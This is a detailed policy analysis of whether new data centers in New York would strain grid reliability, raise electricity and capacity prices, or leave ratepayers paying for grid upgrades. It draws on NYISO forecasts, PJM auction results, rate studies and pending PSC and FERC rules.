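Nobody expects all of the requested capacity to be built. A more realistic assumption is a tenth of it, or 1,200 MW, which is still nearly three times the margin. The table shows how much of the 2026 margin would be left in several cases. Required reserves are held constant, and supply is assumed not to change except where noted.

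| Case | Change in the margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| NYISO's forecast for summer 2026 | None | 417 MW |
| All 12,000 MW of requests | −12,000 MW | −11,583 MW |
| A tenth of the requests, 1,200 MW | −1,200 MW | −783 MW |
| 1,200 MW that cuts its demand by half at the peak | −600 MW | −183 MW |
| 1,200 MW that cuts its demand by two-thirds at the peak | −400 MW | 17 MW |
| 1,200 MW of demand and 1,200 MW of dependable new supply | None | 417 MW |
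| No data centers, but 517 MW of existing plants close | −517 MW | −100 MW |

The last row uses the combined capacity of the small gas generators that the state-owned New York Power Authority plans to retire by 2031. Closing them would use up the 2026 margin even if no new data centers were built.

A negative margin means that on the hottest day NYISO would have to use its reserves or turn to emergency measures, such as paying customers to use less power and buying it from neighboring grids. It does not necessarily mean an outage. The table also places years of growth in a single summer, but data centers would open gradually, and power plants would open and close in the meantime.

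### The forecast to 2036

NYISO's ten-year study accounts for those changes but uses a different test. The state may run short of power on no more than one day in ten years, on average, after operators have tried every emergency measure. On this test, the near future looks much safer. Figures in Popa and Burrell imply that in 2027 the state could lose about 1,900 MW of fully dependable capacity and still pass. An extra 1,200 MW of data centers that year would therefore not breach the standard, although it is three times the summer margin. But the state passes only with help from its neighbors, which the study limits to 3,400 MW in 2027. The surplus also shrinks to about 350 MW by 2032.

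Walton (2026), in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, reports that NYISO's final figures put the statewide deficiency at about 225 MW in 2033, the first of its kind, and more than 1,850 MW by 2036. In the draft, shortages in 2036 occur at a rate of about six days in ten years instead of one. The study projects a deficiency even though it counts about 6,200 MW of proposed solar, wind and battery projects as built.

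Without the 1,700 MW of demand from data centers, the shortfall in 2036 would be roughly 150 MW. But the study also assumes that about 2,600 MW of aging plants will have broken down or closed by then, and if those plants kept running there would be no shortfall. Data centers would therefore make a shortage considerably worse, but they would not be its only cause.

The study also projects shortages in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley, starting about a year before the statewide shortage. These result largely from plant closures and limits on how much power the lines into the area can carry. They overlap with the statewide shortage, so adding all three together would count much of the same need twice. Popa and Burrell estimate that 2,000 MW of new capacity in the city would probably resolve all three.

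### Flexible demand and new supply

A data center that cuts its demand for a few hours when the grid is short of power needs much less new generating capacity. If new data centers can do this, the 2036 shortfall drops from about 1,850 MW to 850 MW in one NYISO scenario, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall*. In an earlier NYISO assessment, a projected 2034 shortfall disappeared once NYISO assumed that some large customers would be flexible, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO: Large Load Flexibility Eliminates 2034 Shortfall Concern*.

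A data center that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose only slightly more than 1 percent of its running time. Operators can pause AI training more easily than they can turn away users, so some sites could cut their power use much more than others. Sites with backup generators could also keep computing without drawing from the grid, but the generators would give off diesel fumes nearby.

NYISO's market monitor found that most large customers in the queue do not intend to reduce their demand at the peak or build their own generation. A promise to reduce demand may not be binding either. A cryptocurrency mine can pass NYISO's study because it plans to shut down at the peak, and it is unclear whether anything then stops it from converting to a business that runs all the time. The monitor recommends a separate kind of connection for customers who agree to cut their demand. They would connect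 sooner and pay less, but would need a new study before switching to uninterrupted service. NYISO cannot impose this by itself, because utilities and the state control most of the process.

New supply would also help, but a data center can open faster than the power plants it needs. Supply also varies by season. NYISO models the new cable from Quebec to New York City, which began delivering power in May 2026, as supplying 1,250 MW in summer and nothing in winter. Winter accounts for almost none of the shortage risk in 2033 but about 40 percent of it in 2036, when electric heating has raised demand and gas plants without guaranteed fuel may be unable to run. Solar panels contribute little on a January evening, while a data center draws about as much power as it does in July. A developer that offers to match its demand with solar farms could therefore cover all the electricity it uses in a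 year and still leave the grid short of power on the coldest night.

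## Do data centers raise the price of power for everyone else?

A data center pays for its own electricity, but its demand can raise the market price that everyone else pays. In the regions with the most data centers, that increase is already substantial. The effect on household bills is less certain, because most of a New York bill goes to wires and other costs that a large new customer can help cover. New York had few large data centers running by July 2026, and bills there had risen mainly for other reasons.

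### How demand changes the energy price

The most expensive plant needed in an hour sets the energy price for everyone, and according to NYISO that plant often burns natural gas. A gas plant's costs depend mostly on the price of gas and how much gas it burns per megawatt-hour.

A new data center can raise power prices more when gas is expensive. An efficient gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu, a measure of heat) to generate one MWh, and an old one might need 10. NYISO (2026) reported in a January press release that gas at a main delivery point for the Northeast averaged $4.64 per MMBtu in 2025. At that price, the fuel for one MWh costs about $32 at the efficient plant and $46 at the old one. If a new data center forced NYISO to call on the old plant, the price for that hour would rise by about $14 per MWh. In 2024, when gas averaged $2.10, it would have risen by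 only about $6.

In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated how much data centers raise power prices nationwide. They modeled the cheapest way for about 3,400 generating units to meet demand in each hour from 2021 to September 2025, then ran the model again without the data centers. They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale energy prices by 2 to 6 percent on average. By late 2025 the increase was roughly $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh, which would add $0.30 to $1.20 to the monthly bill of a household using 600 kWh a month. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows how close to capacity data centers run.

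In Virginia and the Carolinas, which have the country's densest cluster of data centers, the increase was about $5 per MWh, or more than 10 percent. In Texas, which has the second most data centers, it was less than $1, probably because developers there have built so much new supply. In the model's moderate scenarios, wholesale prices in 2028 are about 20 percent higher than they would be without data centers. They are 50 percent higher if every announced project opens and runs at full capacity, which Kay and colleagues consider highly improbable. The model may overstate the effect in places that import power, as New York does, because it assumes that local plants supply all of a data center's electricity.

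### How demand changes the capacity price

NYISO prices capacity with a demand curve, which sets a high price when there is barely enough capacity and a lower one as the surplus grows. For summer 2026, electricity suppliers needed 39,315 MW of capacity to cover a forecast peak of 31,578 MW. The capacity figure counts plants at their full rating, with no allowance for breakdowns, so it is higher than the figures behind the reliability margin. Each megawatt of peak demand requires about 1.25 MW of capacity, so a 50 MW data center reduces the surplus by about 62 MW. The data center's supplier pays for those 62 MW, but the smaller surplus also raises the price of the other 39,000 MW, which everyone else pays for.

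The curve is especially steep in New York City, which has its own requirement because power lines can bring in only a limited amount of electricity. Potomac Economics (2025), NYISO's market monitor, calculated that a 743 MW change in the city's requirement would move the price by about $150 per kilowatt-year, or $12.50 to keep one kilowatt available for a month. At that rate, adding 50 MW to the requirement would raise the city's price by about 84 cents per kilowatt-month. A data center upstate would move the price less, because the statewide market is much larger, but more customers would pay the increase.

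Plant closures raise the price in the same way, even when no new data center opens. RTO Insider's *NYISO Monitor* reports that New York City's capacity costs rose 221 percent in the first quarter of one year, after 600 MW of old plants retired and the local requirement rose by more than 300 MW.

To see what a higher capacity price means for a household, suppose the price rises by $1 per kilowatt-month across the state. Assume that suppliers pay the increase on all the capacity they need and pass it on evenly per kilowatt-hour, and that New Yorkers use 150 million MWh a year. The daily totals for November and December 2025 in Johnson (2026), *Market Operations Report*, correspond to 142 million and 164 million MWh a year, so 150 million is a reasonable round number.

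39,315,000 kW × $1 × 12 months = $472 million a year

$472 million ÷ 150 million MWh = $3.15 per MWh, or 0.31 cents per kWh

600 kWh × 0.315 cents = $1.89 a month

The real cost would be a little lower, because NYISO discounts each plant's capacity for expected breakdowns before suppliers pay for it. If the discounted total were 34,000 MW, the increase would be $408 million a year, or about $1.60 a month for the household. A $5 increase in the capacity price would cost the household $8 to $9.50 a month. Long-term contracts would delay some of the increase. Households may account for more than an even share, because homes with air conditioning use a lot of power at the peak.

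A data center might also avoid some of its own share of the cost. Each supplier's share depends on how much power its customers use in the hour of highest statewide demand. A customer that cuts back in that hour lowers its supplier's share, and under some conditions it can also collect a capacity payment for the same reduction. NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit estimated that this overlap shifted $34 million onto other suppliers in the year starting May 2025. The estimate covers all types of customers, but large data centers that cut their demand at the peak could increase the amount shifted.

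New York has had trouble attracting the new power plants that would bring high capacity prices back down. *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report* (LeeVanSchaick, 2026) finds that revenues from 2023 to 2025 were too low to pay for a new gas turbine, or for a new battery without more subsidies. Permits are another obstacle. In 2021 the state refused air permits for a 536 MW gas plant in Newburgh because it conflicted with New York's climate law. Without new plants, the owners of existing ones earn more for the same capacity. NYISO MMU also warns that developers could keep building data centers even when capacity prices are higher than a new power plant needs to break even.

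### What happened in PJM

The best evidence that data centers can raise capacity prices comes from PJM, the neighboring grid. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated what PJM's capacity auctions would have cost without data center demand and compared that with the actual cost.

| Auction | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
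| July 2025 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

RTO Insider reported the monitor's figures for the 2024 auction, and Utility Dive reported those for July 2026 and for all four auctions combined. The July 2025 row is the total minus the other three auctions. In the first months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale price of power in PJM, or 9 percent, according to Utility Dive (2026). If suppliers passed all of that on, a household using 600 kWh a month would pay about $6.30 more a month. The figure leaves out any effect on the price of energy itself.

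Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet. In PJM's December 2025 auction, which covered the year beginning in June 2027, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for facilities that might open by then, Utility Dive reported. Customers will pay the higher price even if those facilities open late or never open. New York is less exposed to this problem because NYISO's auctions cover the coming season or month, so a data center proposed for 2030 does not affect the state's capacity price in 2026.

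The monitor's method probably attributes too much of the price increase to data centers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, attributes about half of the jump in prices at the 2024 auction to growing demand, primarily from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements, new market rules and lower ratings for fossil-fuel plants. The monitor's 63 percent is a share of the total cost, so its share of the increase must be at least as high. The two estimates can differ because the causes reinforce each other. Data centers would have raised the price less if fewer plants had closed, so part of the increase comes from the two causes together. Removing only the data centers from the calculation attributes all of that joint effect to them.

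Data centers are a major cause even by E3's lower estimate. In its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), Monitoring Analytics also judged the results of three of these auctions uncompetitive, so weak competition may have added to what customers paid.

New York is unlikely to see demand growth on PJM's scale. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will rise 17 percent in four years, from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts in 2030, largely because of data centers. NYISO forecasts 1.7 gigawatts of new data centers by 2036, equal to about 5 percent of New York's peak demand, spread over a decade. But New York has little spare capacity to begin with, and in both grids new power plants lag behind data centers.

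### Why rates often rose less where demand grew

Retail rates have followed a different pattern from PJM's capacity prices. E3 found that rates rose least in the states where demand grew fastest, such as Texas and Virginia, while California and New York, where demand fell, had some of the largest increases. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, had already found that average prices tended to rise more slowly where electricity sales grew. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) says of data centers' effect, "It could go either way."

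Utilities have large fixed costs, so higher sales can lower rates by spreading those costs over more electricity. But the comparison between states does not prove that growth kept rates down, because companies may have chosen to build where power was already cheap and likely to stay cheap. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) tries to correct for this. The institute, which is largely funded by utilities, concludes that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024.

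A 2026 study from the University of Southern California reached a different result for a similar period. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a summary by one of the study's two researchers, reports that doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with a 0.62 percent increase in residential prices, less than $1 a month for a typical household. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities. For investor-owned utilities, which serve most New Yorkers, the study found no statistically significant effect. Across 55 price zones outside New York, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center opened. NCEA publishes work that blames renewable energy for rising rates, so it has an interest in clearing data centers of blame. But its summary acknowledges that the study covers years when most grids had adequate reserves, and that the effect could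 grow as those reserves shrink.

Local comparisons have also found little effect on bills. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared electricity bills in ZIP codes with data centers to those in ZIP codes that had similar bills before the data centers opened. The difference was about $0.90 a month and not statistically significant. But this method can detect only effects near the data center. If data centers raise the capacity price throughout PJM, bills go up in both groups of ZIP codes, and the comparison doesn't show the increase.

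These results are compatible with the monitor's figures for PJM. Capacity is only one part of a bill, so a fall in the average cost of wires can hide a rise in the cost of capacity. EPRI's data also stop in 2024, before customers began paying the high prices from PJM's 2024 auction in June 2025. Studies from 2026 that look at more recent rates have started to find that PJM is an exception. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, concluded that data centers had generally not raised retail rates except in parts of PJM, according to Dayton Daily News' *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*. E3 reports that a new Berkeley Lab study also found that growth went with smaller rate increases everywhere except PJM. Data centers seem to have done other customers no harm, or even helped them, while the grid had spare capacity, but to have raised their costs once capacity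 ran short.

### The break-even point for New York

A rough calculation shows how far prices could rise before new data centers made New York households worse off. If the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects by 2036 ran at an average of 80 percent of its rating, it would use about 12 million MWh a year, 8 percent of the state's current total. LeeVanSchaick puts supply at about 40 percent of the average residential bill from an investor-owned utility. The calculation treats the other 60 percent as fixed.

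On a $100 bill, the fixed part falls from $60 to $60 ÷ 1.08 = $55.56, which saves the household $4.44. The other $40 pays for supply, so an 11 percent rise in the price of supply ($4.44 ÷ $40) would cancel the saving. New York's wholesale price averaged $74.40 per MWh in 2025, and 11 percent of that is about $8. The increase in PJM was $10.48. An increase that large would raise New York bills even if the data centers needed no new grid equipment.

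Kay and colleagues give the general rule. New demand can lower bills only if the fixed share of the bill is at least

(1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η),

where d is the growth in consumption and η is the percentage by which supply increases when the price rises by 1 percent. With d at 0.08 and a fixed share of 60 percent, η has to be at least 0.72. In the median American market, fixed costs would have to make up 56 percent of the bill. New York's 60 percent is just above that, but in many markets the threshold exceeds 80 percent, and a state with so little spare capacity could well be one of them.

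The 11 percent figure also favors data centers, because it assumes they pay as much toward fixed costs per megawatt-hour as households do. Large customers usually pay much lower delivery rates. If data centers paid half as much toward fixed costs, the saving would be roughly half as large, and a price increase of 5 or 6 percent would cancel it.

### What had raised New York bills by July 2026

New York's residential electricity rates rose 44 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with 32 percent nationally, according to Food & Water Watch's *New York’s Data Center Crisis* (2026). The group, which campaigned for a moratorium, cites the increase as a reason not to add data centers. But most of the increase came before developers filed the bulk of their requests, so unbuilt data centers can't have caused it.

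LeeVanSchaick attributes the rise in retail bills mainly to transmission and distribution charges. Utilities use these charges to replace old equipment, build new lines and repair storm damage, and the PSC approves most of the charges in rate cases. Surcharges for state programs also add to bills. Wholesale energy and capacity together average 34 percent of a residential bill, which limits how much any change in the wholesale market can affect the total.

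The average wholesale price of power rose from $41.81 per MWh in 2024 to $74.40 in 2025, an increase of 78 percent. (Johnson gives $44.67 for 2024, which makes the increase 67 percent.) Gas prices rose by about 120 percent over the same period. For a plant that needs 8 MMBtu of gas per MWh, fuel would have cost $20 more per MWh, about 60 percent of the $33 increase in the price of power. For a plant that needs 10 MMBtu, the extra cost is $25, nearly 80 percent of the increase. LeeVanSchaick also lists higher summer and winter peaks, less hydropower, more exports to Quebec and costlier reserves as causes. Permits under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which makes power plants pay for their carbon dioxide, also added to wholesale costs.

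Power averaged $107.81 per MWh in December 2025, up from $73.20 a year earlier. That increase would add $21 a month to the bill of a household using 600 kWh if its utility bought all its power at the market price. Utilities buy about 70 percent of their winter supply at fixed prices, so the immediate effect was probably closer to $6. NYISO attributes the winter's high prices to expensive gas, limited supply and emergency measures during severe cold.

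Capacity charges rose 38 percent outside New York City in 2025 and stayed about the same in the city. LeeVanSchaick attributes the increase to a higher reserve requirement and lower imports. Data centers in other states may have contributed to the drop in imports, since high prices in PJM give power plants there more reason to sell locally, but LeeVanSchaick does not explain why imports fell. If they did contribute, data centers in Pennsylvania or Virginia could raise New York bills no matter how few New York allows.

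### What the existing data centers have added

The large customers that opened in New York in the past decade, mostly cryptocurrency mines, total about 500 MW, or 1.6 percent of the forecast summer peak. Running nonstop, they would use about 3 percent of the state's electricity. These figures leave out older and smaller data centers, but they suggest that large sites can explain only a small part of the higher peaks in 2025. NYISO's press release on rising prices lists "growing demand from large loads" as one cause, but the figure it gives is a forecast of more than 2,500 MW by 2035, which includes chip factories.

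One study did find a large effect in New York. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimated that mining raised upstate electricity costs by $204 million a year for households and $92 million for small businesses. That was $88 for the average household and $168 for the average small business, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. The study isolated mining's effect on electricity prices by using changes in the price of Bitcoin, because miners use more power when Bitcoin is worth more and its price doesn't depend on conditions on New York's grid.

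These figures are the most relevant to Hochul's claim because they come from her own state and from customers that use electricity much as data centers do, but they look high. Even if all 500 MW had run without a break, the combined $296 million would come to $68 per megawatt-hour the miners used, almost as much as the power itself cost on average in 2025. Local conditions may explain part of this. Few New Yorkers buy their power from a utility like the municipal one in Plattsburgh, a center of the mining boom. It has a limited allotment of cheap hydropower, and once miners had used that up, the city had to buy the rest of its power at market prices.

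Food & Water Watch writes that mining "is costing" upstate households $204 million a year, but the estimate is for an earlier boom and doesn't measure the effect on bills in 2026. The group's argument that prices can rise "regardless of who pays for new infrastructure" is stronger. A data center could pay for every wire and substation it needs and still force NYISO to call on a more expensive power plant. Even a data center that left the grid and burned its own gas would compete with power plants for fuel, and the price of gas largely determines the price of electricity in New York.

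## Who pays for grid upgrades and for projects that never arrive?

New York already makes a new electricity customer pay for much of the equipment that connects it to the grid. Other ratepayers risk having to pay mainly when an upgrade serves several customers, or when a data center uses far less power than its developer asked for. A contract with a minimum payment can remove much of that risk, but New York was still working out its rules in December 2026.

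In her January 2026 State of the State address, Hochul said that data centers "leave ratepayers footing the bill", according to E&E News' *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns*. Few large data centers had opened in New York by then, so her claim depends on how the state's rules would treat the projects now in the queue.

### What a new customer pays for directly

The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) follows a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which a new customer is responsible for the grid upgrades that directly benefit it. The PSC cites a 2010 order on Con Edison's rates for this principle. State law requires a utility to serve any building within 100 feet of its lines once it receives a written application and payment. If the building is farther away, the PSC may require the customer to pay for materials and installation. Customers also pay to install new facilities,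 including upgrades found necessary during the connection process.

How much a large data center pays for grid upgrades depends on its contract with the local utility. NYISO's *Comments of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc* (2025) describes the steps. NYISO first studies the project's effect on the grid and makes a nonbinding list of upgrades that might be needed. The utility then does its own study and decides on the upgrades. Finally, the developer and the utility sign an agreement that covers the cost and schedule of the work. NYISO is not a party to that agreement, so the protection for other customers depends on what the utility negotiates and what its PSC-approved rates require.

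"Directly benefit" is hard to apply to equipment that several customers will use. Suppose the first data center in an area needs a new substation, and it makes sense to build one large enough for four. If the first developer pays for all of it, the next three use it for free. If the first developer pays a quarter, other ratepayers pay the rest until three more data centers arrive, which may never happen. The PSC dealt with a similar problem in 2021 for small power projects, such as solar farms, by splitting the cost of an upgrade among all the projects that benefit. It has said the lessons may be useful for large customers.

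### What all customers share

A large new customer can lower other customers' delivery charges by sharing the grid's fixed costs, but only if it pays for more than its own upgrades. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, a summary by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wants large customers to make a minimum contribution partly for this reason. A customer that paid only for its own substation would use the rest of the grid at other people's expense.

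A data center with its own power plant can also pay less toward the grid. One NYISO program lets a customer subtract the output of its on-site generator before NYISO calculates certain charges. A 400 MW data center with a 300 MW generator could then pay as if it were a 100 MW customer, although it might need the other 300 MW from the grid whenever the generator broke down. FERC objects to this treatment of transmission costs, according to *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, a NYISO presentation (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026). NYISO has proposed ending the program.

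### When a customer uses less than it asked for

An example with invented figures shows how a stranded cost arises. A developer asks for 400 MW, and the utility builds an upgrade that costs $30 million a year in loan repayments, profit and upkeep. The data center pays $8 a month for each kilowatt of its demand. At full size it pays

400,000 kW × $8 × 12 months = $38.4 million a year.

That covers the upgrade and leaves $8.4 million toward the rest of the grid. The table shows what happens if the data center turns out smaller. The last column is based on three assumptions: the utility's other customers use 10 million MWh a year, they share any surplus or shortfall evenly per kilowatt-hour, and a household uses 600 kWh a month.

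| Actual demand | Yearly payment | Surplus or shortfall | Change in a household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | $38.4 million | $8.4 million surplus | −$0.50 |
| 312.5 MW | $30 million | None | None |
| 100 MW | $9.6 million | $20.4 million shortfall | +$1.22 |
| 0 MW (never arrives) | $0 | $30 million shortfall | +$1.80 |

A project can therefore lower or raise bills, and when construction starts, nobody knows which it will do. A single failure raises bills only slightly, but five failures on this scale at one utility would add $9 a month.

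Other customers can lose money for a while even if the project succeeds. Suppose the data center opens in stages and uses 100 MW in the first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth. Over those four years, it pays $96 million while the upgrade costs $120 million. At full size, it needs almost three more years to make up the $24 million difference, before interest. If it closes after five years, $15.6 million of that difference is still unpaid, along with the rest of the upgrade's cost.

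A minimum bill is the usual remedy. If the contract requires the data center to pay for at least 85 percent of the 400 MW it requested, the data center owes $32.6 million a year even when it uses only 100 MW, and other customers lose nothing. A 60 percent minimum would bring in $23 million and leave other customers $7 million short. In this example, the minimum has to be at least 78 percent to prevent a shortfall.

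The contract also has to last long enough, and the utility has to be able to collect what it is owed. Transformers and power lines can last 40 years, so a 12-year contract leaves other customers at risk of paying for them over the remaining 28, although a new customer may want the capacity by then. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and a bankrupt company with an empty building can't pay a minimum bill. Utilities therefore ask for collateral, such as a cash deposit or a bank guarantee. They can also ask the developer to pay for the upgrade before construction starts, which leaves other customers much less to cover if the project fails.

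### The Energize NY proceeding

The PSC opened the Energize NY proceeding a month after Hochul's speech. It wants data centers to pay the costs they impose on the electric system, and it is looking for ways large new customers could lower everyone's rates. The PSC noted that data centers often bring fewer jobs than other industries, so it may treat them more strictly than factories.

The PSC asked the public eight questions, with first comments due in April 2026 and replies in May. One was how to divide costs so that data centers pay for those they cause. Another was how to verify a project's demand before planners include it in their forecasts, which matters because utilities build to those forecasts. The PSC also listed measures it might adopt, including long-term contracts, special charges, and requirements that data centers supply their own generation or storage or cut their demand when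 the grid needs it.

The groups that have taken positions mostly accept that data centers should cover their own costs. NYSEIA, the state's solar industry association, told the PSC that large new customers should not add to existing ratepayers' costs and warned that the current rules risk stranded costs. Its members would gain from any requirement to buy clean power. The Business Council of New York State's *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)* opposes the Legislature's moratorium bill, but the council expects the state to adopt new connection rules, which it says could include financial surety (a guarantee that the developer will pay).

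Data center companies have taken a similar position in other states. In comments on a model tariff in Pennsylvania, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, agreed that growth in demand raises "real planning and cost allocation questions". Developers have little at stake in that concession and much more in the size of the deposit, the length of the contract and the percentage in the minimum bill.

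In a parallel federal case, FERC (2026) recorded in August 2026 that six of New York's investor-owned utilities intended to propose rules on allocating and recovering the costs of serving large customers, possibly with a standard cost recovery agreement. The utilities also pointed to their right to recover "all of its reasonably incurred costs, plus a reasonable return on investment". Unless regulators find the spending unreasonable, a utility that builds for a data center that never arrives can therefore usually collect the money from its other customers, so it has less reason than they do to worry about building too much.

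In July, Hochul added to the proceeding by ordering DPS to form a Data Center Interconnection Working Group within 60 days, by September 12. DLA Piper reports that the group's subjects include how to apply "beneficiary pays" to both network upgrades and resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet demand. Extending the principle to resource adequacy would require a data center to help pay for the generating capacity it makes necessary, which could offset part of its effect on capacity prices.

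By late 2026 the PSC had still not said what data centers would pay. Twenty-four organizations, including Earthjustice and Seneca Lake Guardian, filed comments on November 4 on the draft scope of the environmental review in the same case. Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Who pays for AI?* (2026) that they found the proposed safeguards too vague to evaluate. The draft referred to cost allocation and new charges without explaining which expenses developers would pay. This is not surprising so early in the review, but it left ratepayers with no specific protection. The DPS white paper is due in February 2027, and the public can comment on it before the PSC decides, so binding rules are unlikely before spring 2027.

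### Federal pressure on New York's rules

On June 18, 2026, before Hochul signed her order, FERC made a preliminary finding that NYISO's tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms, was unjust, unreasonable and unduly discriminatory. Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection* (2026) lists five areas where FERC wanted reform, one of which includes preventing cost shifts. FERC sent similar orders to the five other regional grid operators it regulates, so it was not singling out New York. But the finding supports Hochul's claim better than anything she said herself, because it comes from a regulator that examined the rules and has no stake in a New York election.

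Gilbraith and Stuart explain that FERC was worried about stranded costs. FERC prefers a standard agreement that requires a minimum contribution toward the transmission owner's costs, though NYISO may propose another form of protection. FERC also suggested nonrefundable application fees, requirements that become stricter as a project moves through its studies, and having developers disclose similar requests they had made for the same project. These measures would make it more expensive to keep a speculative project in the queue.

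NYISO's July proposals would let some data centers connect without waiting for grid upgrades. A data center that can reduce its demand on instruction could take "non-firm" service and offer no more than $200 per MWh for power. When the market price rose above that, NYISO would cut the data center's supply. The utility might then never need to build the upgrade, so there would be no upgrade to pay for if the project never arrived. The proposals cover customers of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts, so the PSC would still have to write the rules for data centers on lower-voltage lines.

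NYISO and five other grid operators filed new rules with FERC between November 13 and 19, according to the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that proposals across the country covered flexible demand, data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information.

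The New York utilities told FERC that they wanted to build the PSC's decisions on cost allocation into their federal rules, but their filings were due on November 16, three months before the deadline for the DPS white paper. They could file a framework and add the PSC's decisions later. Until then, an agreement might require a minimum contribution without settling how much of the grid's cost a data center should pay.

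### The Grid Acceleration Fund and the separate rate class

Hochul's own proposal is a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which her order tells DPS to consider. DPS doesn't have to create it. Data centers might have to do four things under it, and each deals with a different cost:

- Upfront payments would cover upgrades before the utility borrows to build them.
- Demand response, which means using less power when the grid is short, would reduce the need for new power plants and lines.
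- Contributions toward new clean electricity would add supply to offset the new demand.
- An insurance pool would pay for equipment that speculative projects leave behind.

A similar idea already existed in the Legislature. In October 2025, Senator Rachel May introduced a bill to create a grid modernization surcharge and a fund to go with it (New York State Senate, 2025).

The insurance pool is the newest part of Hochul's proposal and the hardest to design. Suppose, with invented figures again, that ten developers each need an upgrade costing $30 million a year, that one project in five fails, and that the utility needs three years to find another customer for the equipment. Each failure would cost $90 million, so two would cost $180 million, and each developer would have to contribute $18 million. But data centers tend to fail for the same reasons. If demand for AI computing dropped and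 six of the ten projects collapsed, the loss would be $540 million, three times what the pool held. A flat contribution would also make solid developers pay for reckless ones. Collateral from each developer avoids both problems, so a pool works better as a backup.

The Legislature's bill would require DPS and the PSC to establish a separate rate class for large data centers, so that they pay the electric, drinking water and wastewater costs they cause. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Anna Kelles compares the bill with the fund and calls it a step further. That is fair, since the order only asks DPS to consider a fund.

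If data centers share a rate class with factories and hospitals, the factories and hospitals help pay for any upgrade the data centers need. If data centers have their own class, they pay rates based on the costs they cause, and everyone can see whether those rates cover the costs. But a separate class protects other customers only while its members stay. If a class has three data centers and two of them close, the utility must either triple the third one's share of the fixed costs or charge other customers. The class needs minimum bills and collateral to cover these stranded costs.

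The size at which customers enter a special rate class also matters. In Wisconsin, the utility We Energies proposed a class for customers of 500 MW or more. Critics said the proposal offered too little protection and that data centers could game the system, according to WisPolitics' *Residents raise concerns on data center rate proposal* (2026). A data center nine times the size of the smallest one covered by Hochul's order would fall below We Energies' threshold and stay in an ordinary class.

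### What other tariffs have done

In March 2018, New York's PSC let upstate municipal utilities create a separate tariff for "high density load" customers, mainly cryptocurrency mines and data centers. The tariff protected existing customers from higher costs when new ones used up a utility's cheap hydropower, as miners had in Plattsburgh. The PSC now cites it as an example of how rates can make data centers pay their share. The tariff is a useful legal precedent, but it dealt with the cost of power at small utilities and offers little guidance on a $30 million substation upgrade.

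AEP Ohio, which serves the fast-growing data center cluster around Columbus, has one of the best-known tariffs aimed at stranded costs. Under the tariff, which Ohio's utility commission approved in July 2025, new data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the data center to grow to full size. Developers must also show that they can afford the commitment, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. In the invented example above, these terms would cover the upgrade once the data center reached its full contracted size, but would leave a gap in the early years.

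Requests at AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many developers evidently did not want the power enough to commit to paying for it, though some may have moved to places with easier terms. If New York's requests fell by the same proportion, about 5 of the 12 gigawatts in the order would remain, still three times the data center demand that NYISO expects by 2036. The tariff discouraged speculation, but it is too early to tell whether it kept bills down, because most of the data centers that signed up under it will take years to reach full size.

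Federal regulators are also cautious about how much such rules achieve. In October 2026, FERC approved new terms for large customers of Duke Energy Carolinas. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and described consumer protections as "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

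### Whether cost rules can work without a pause

Contracts with data centers can protect ratepayers from most of the cost of wires and substations, even if the state doesn't limit how many data centers it allows. The contracts need a high minimum bill, a long term and solid collateral, and they must be in place before the utility starts to build. They can't stop a data center from raising the market price of power.

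Ohio's experience gives some support to a pause for that reason. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in the Columbus area in March 2023 and resumed only after the commission approved the tariff. New York's utilities have a legal duty to serve new customers, so they can't simply turn away a risky project while the PSC finishes its work.

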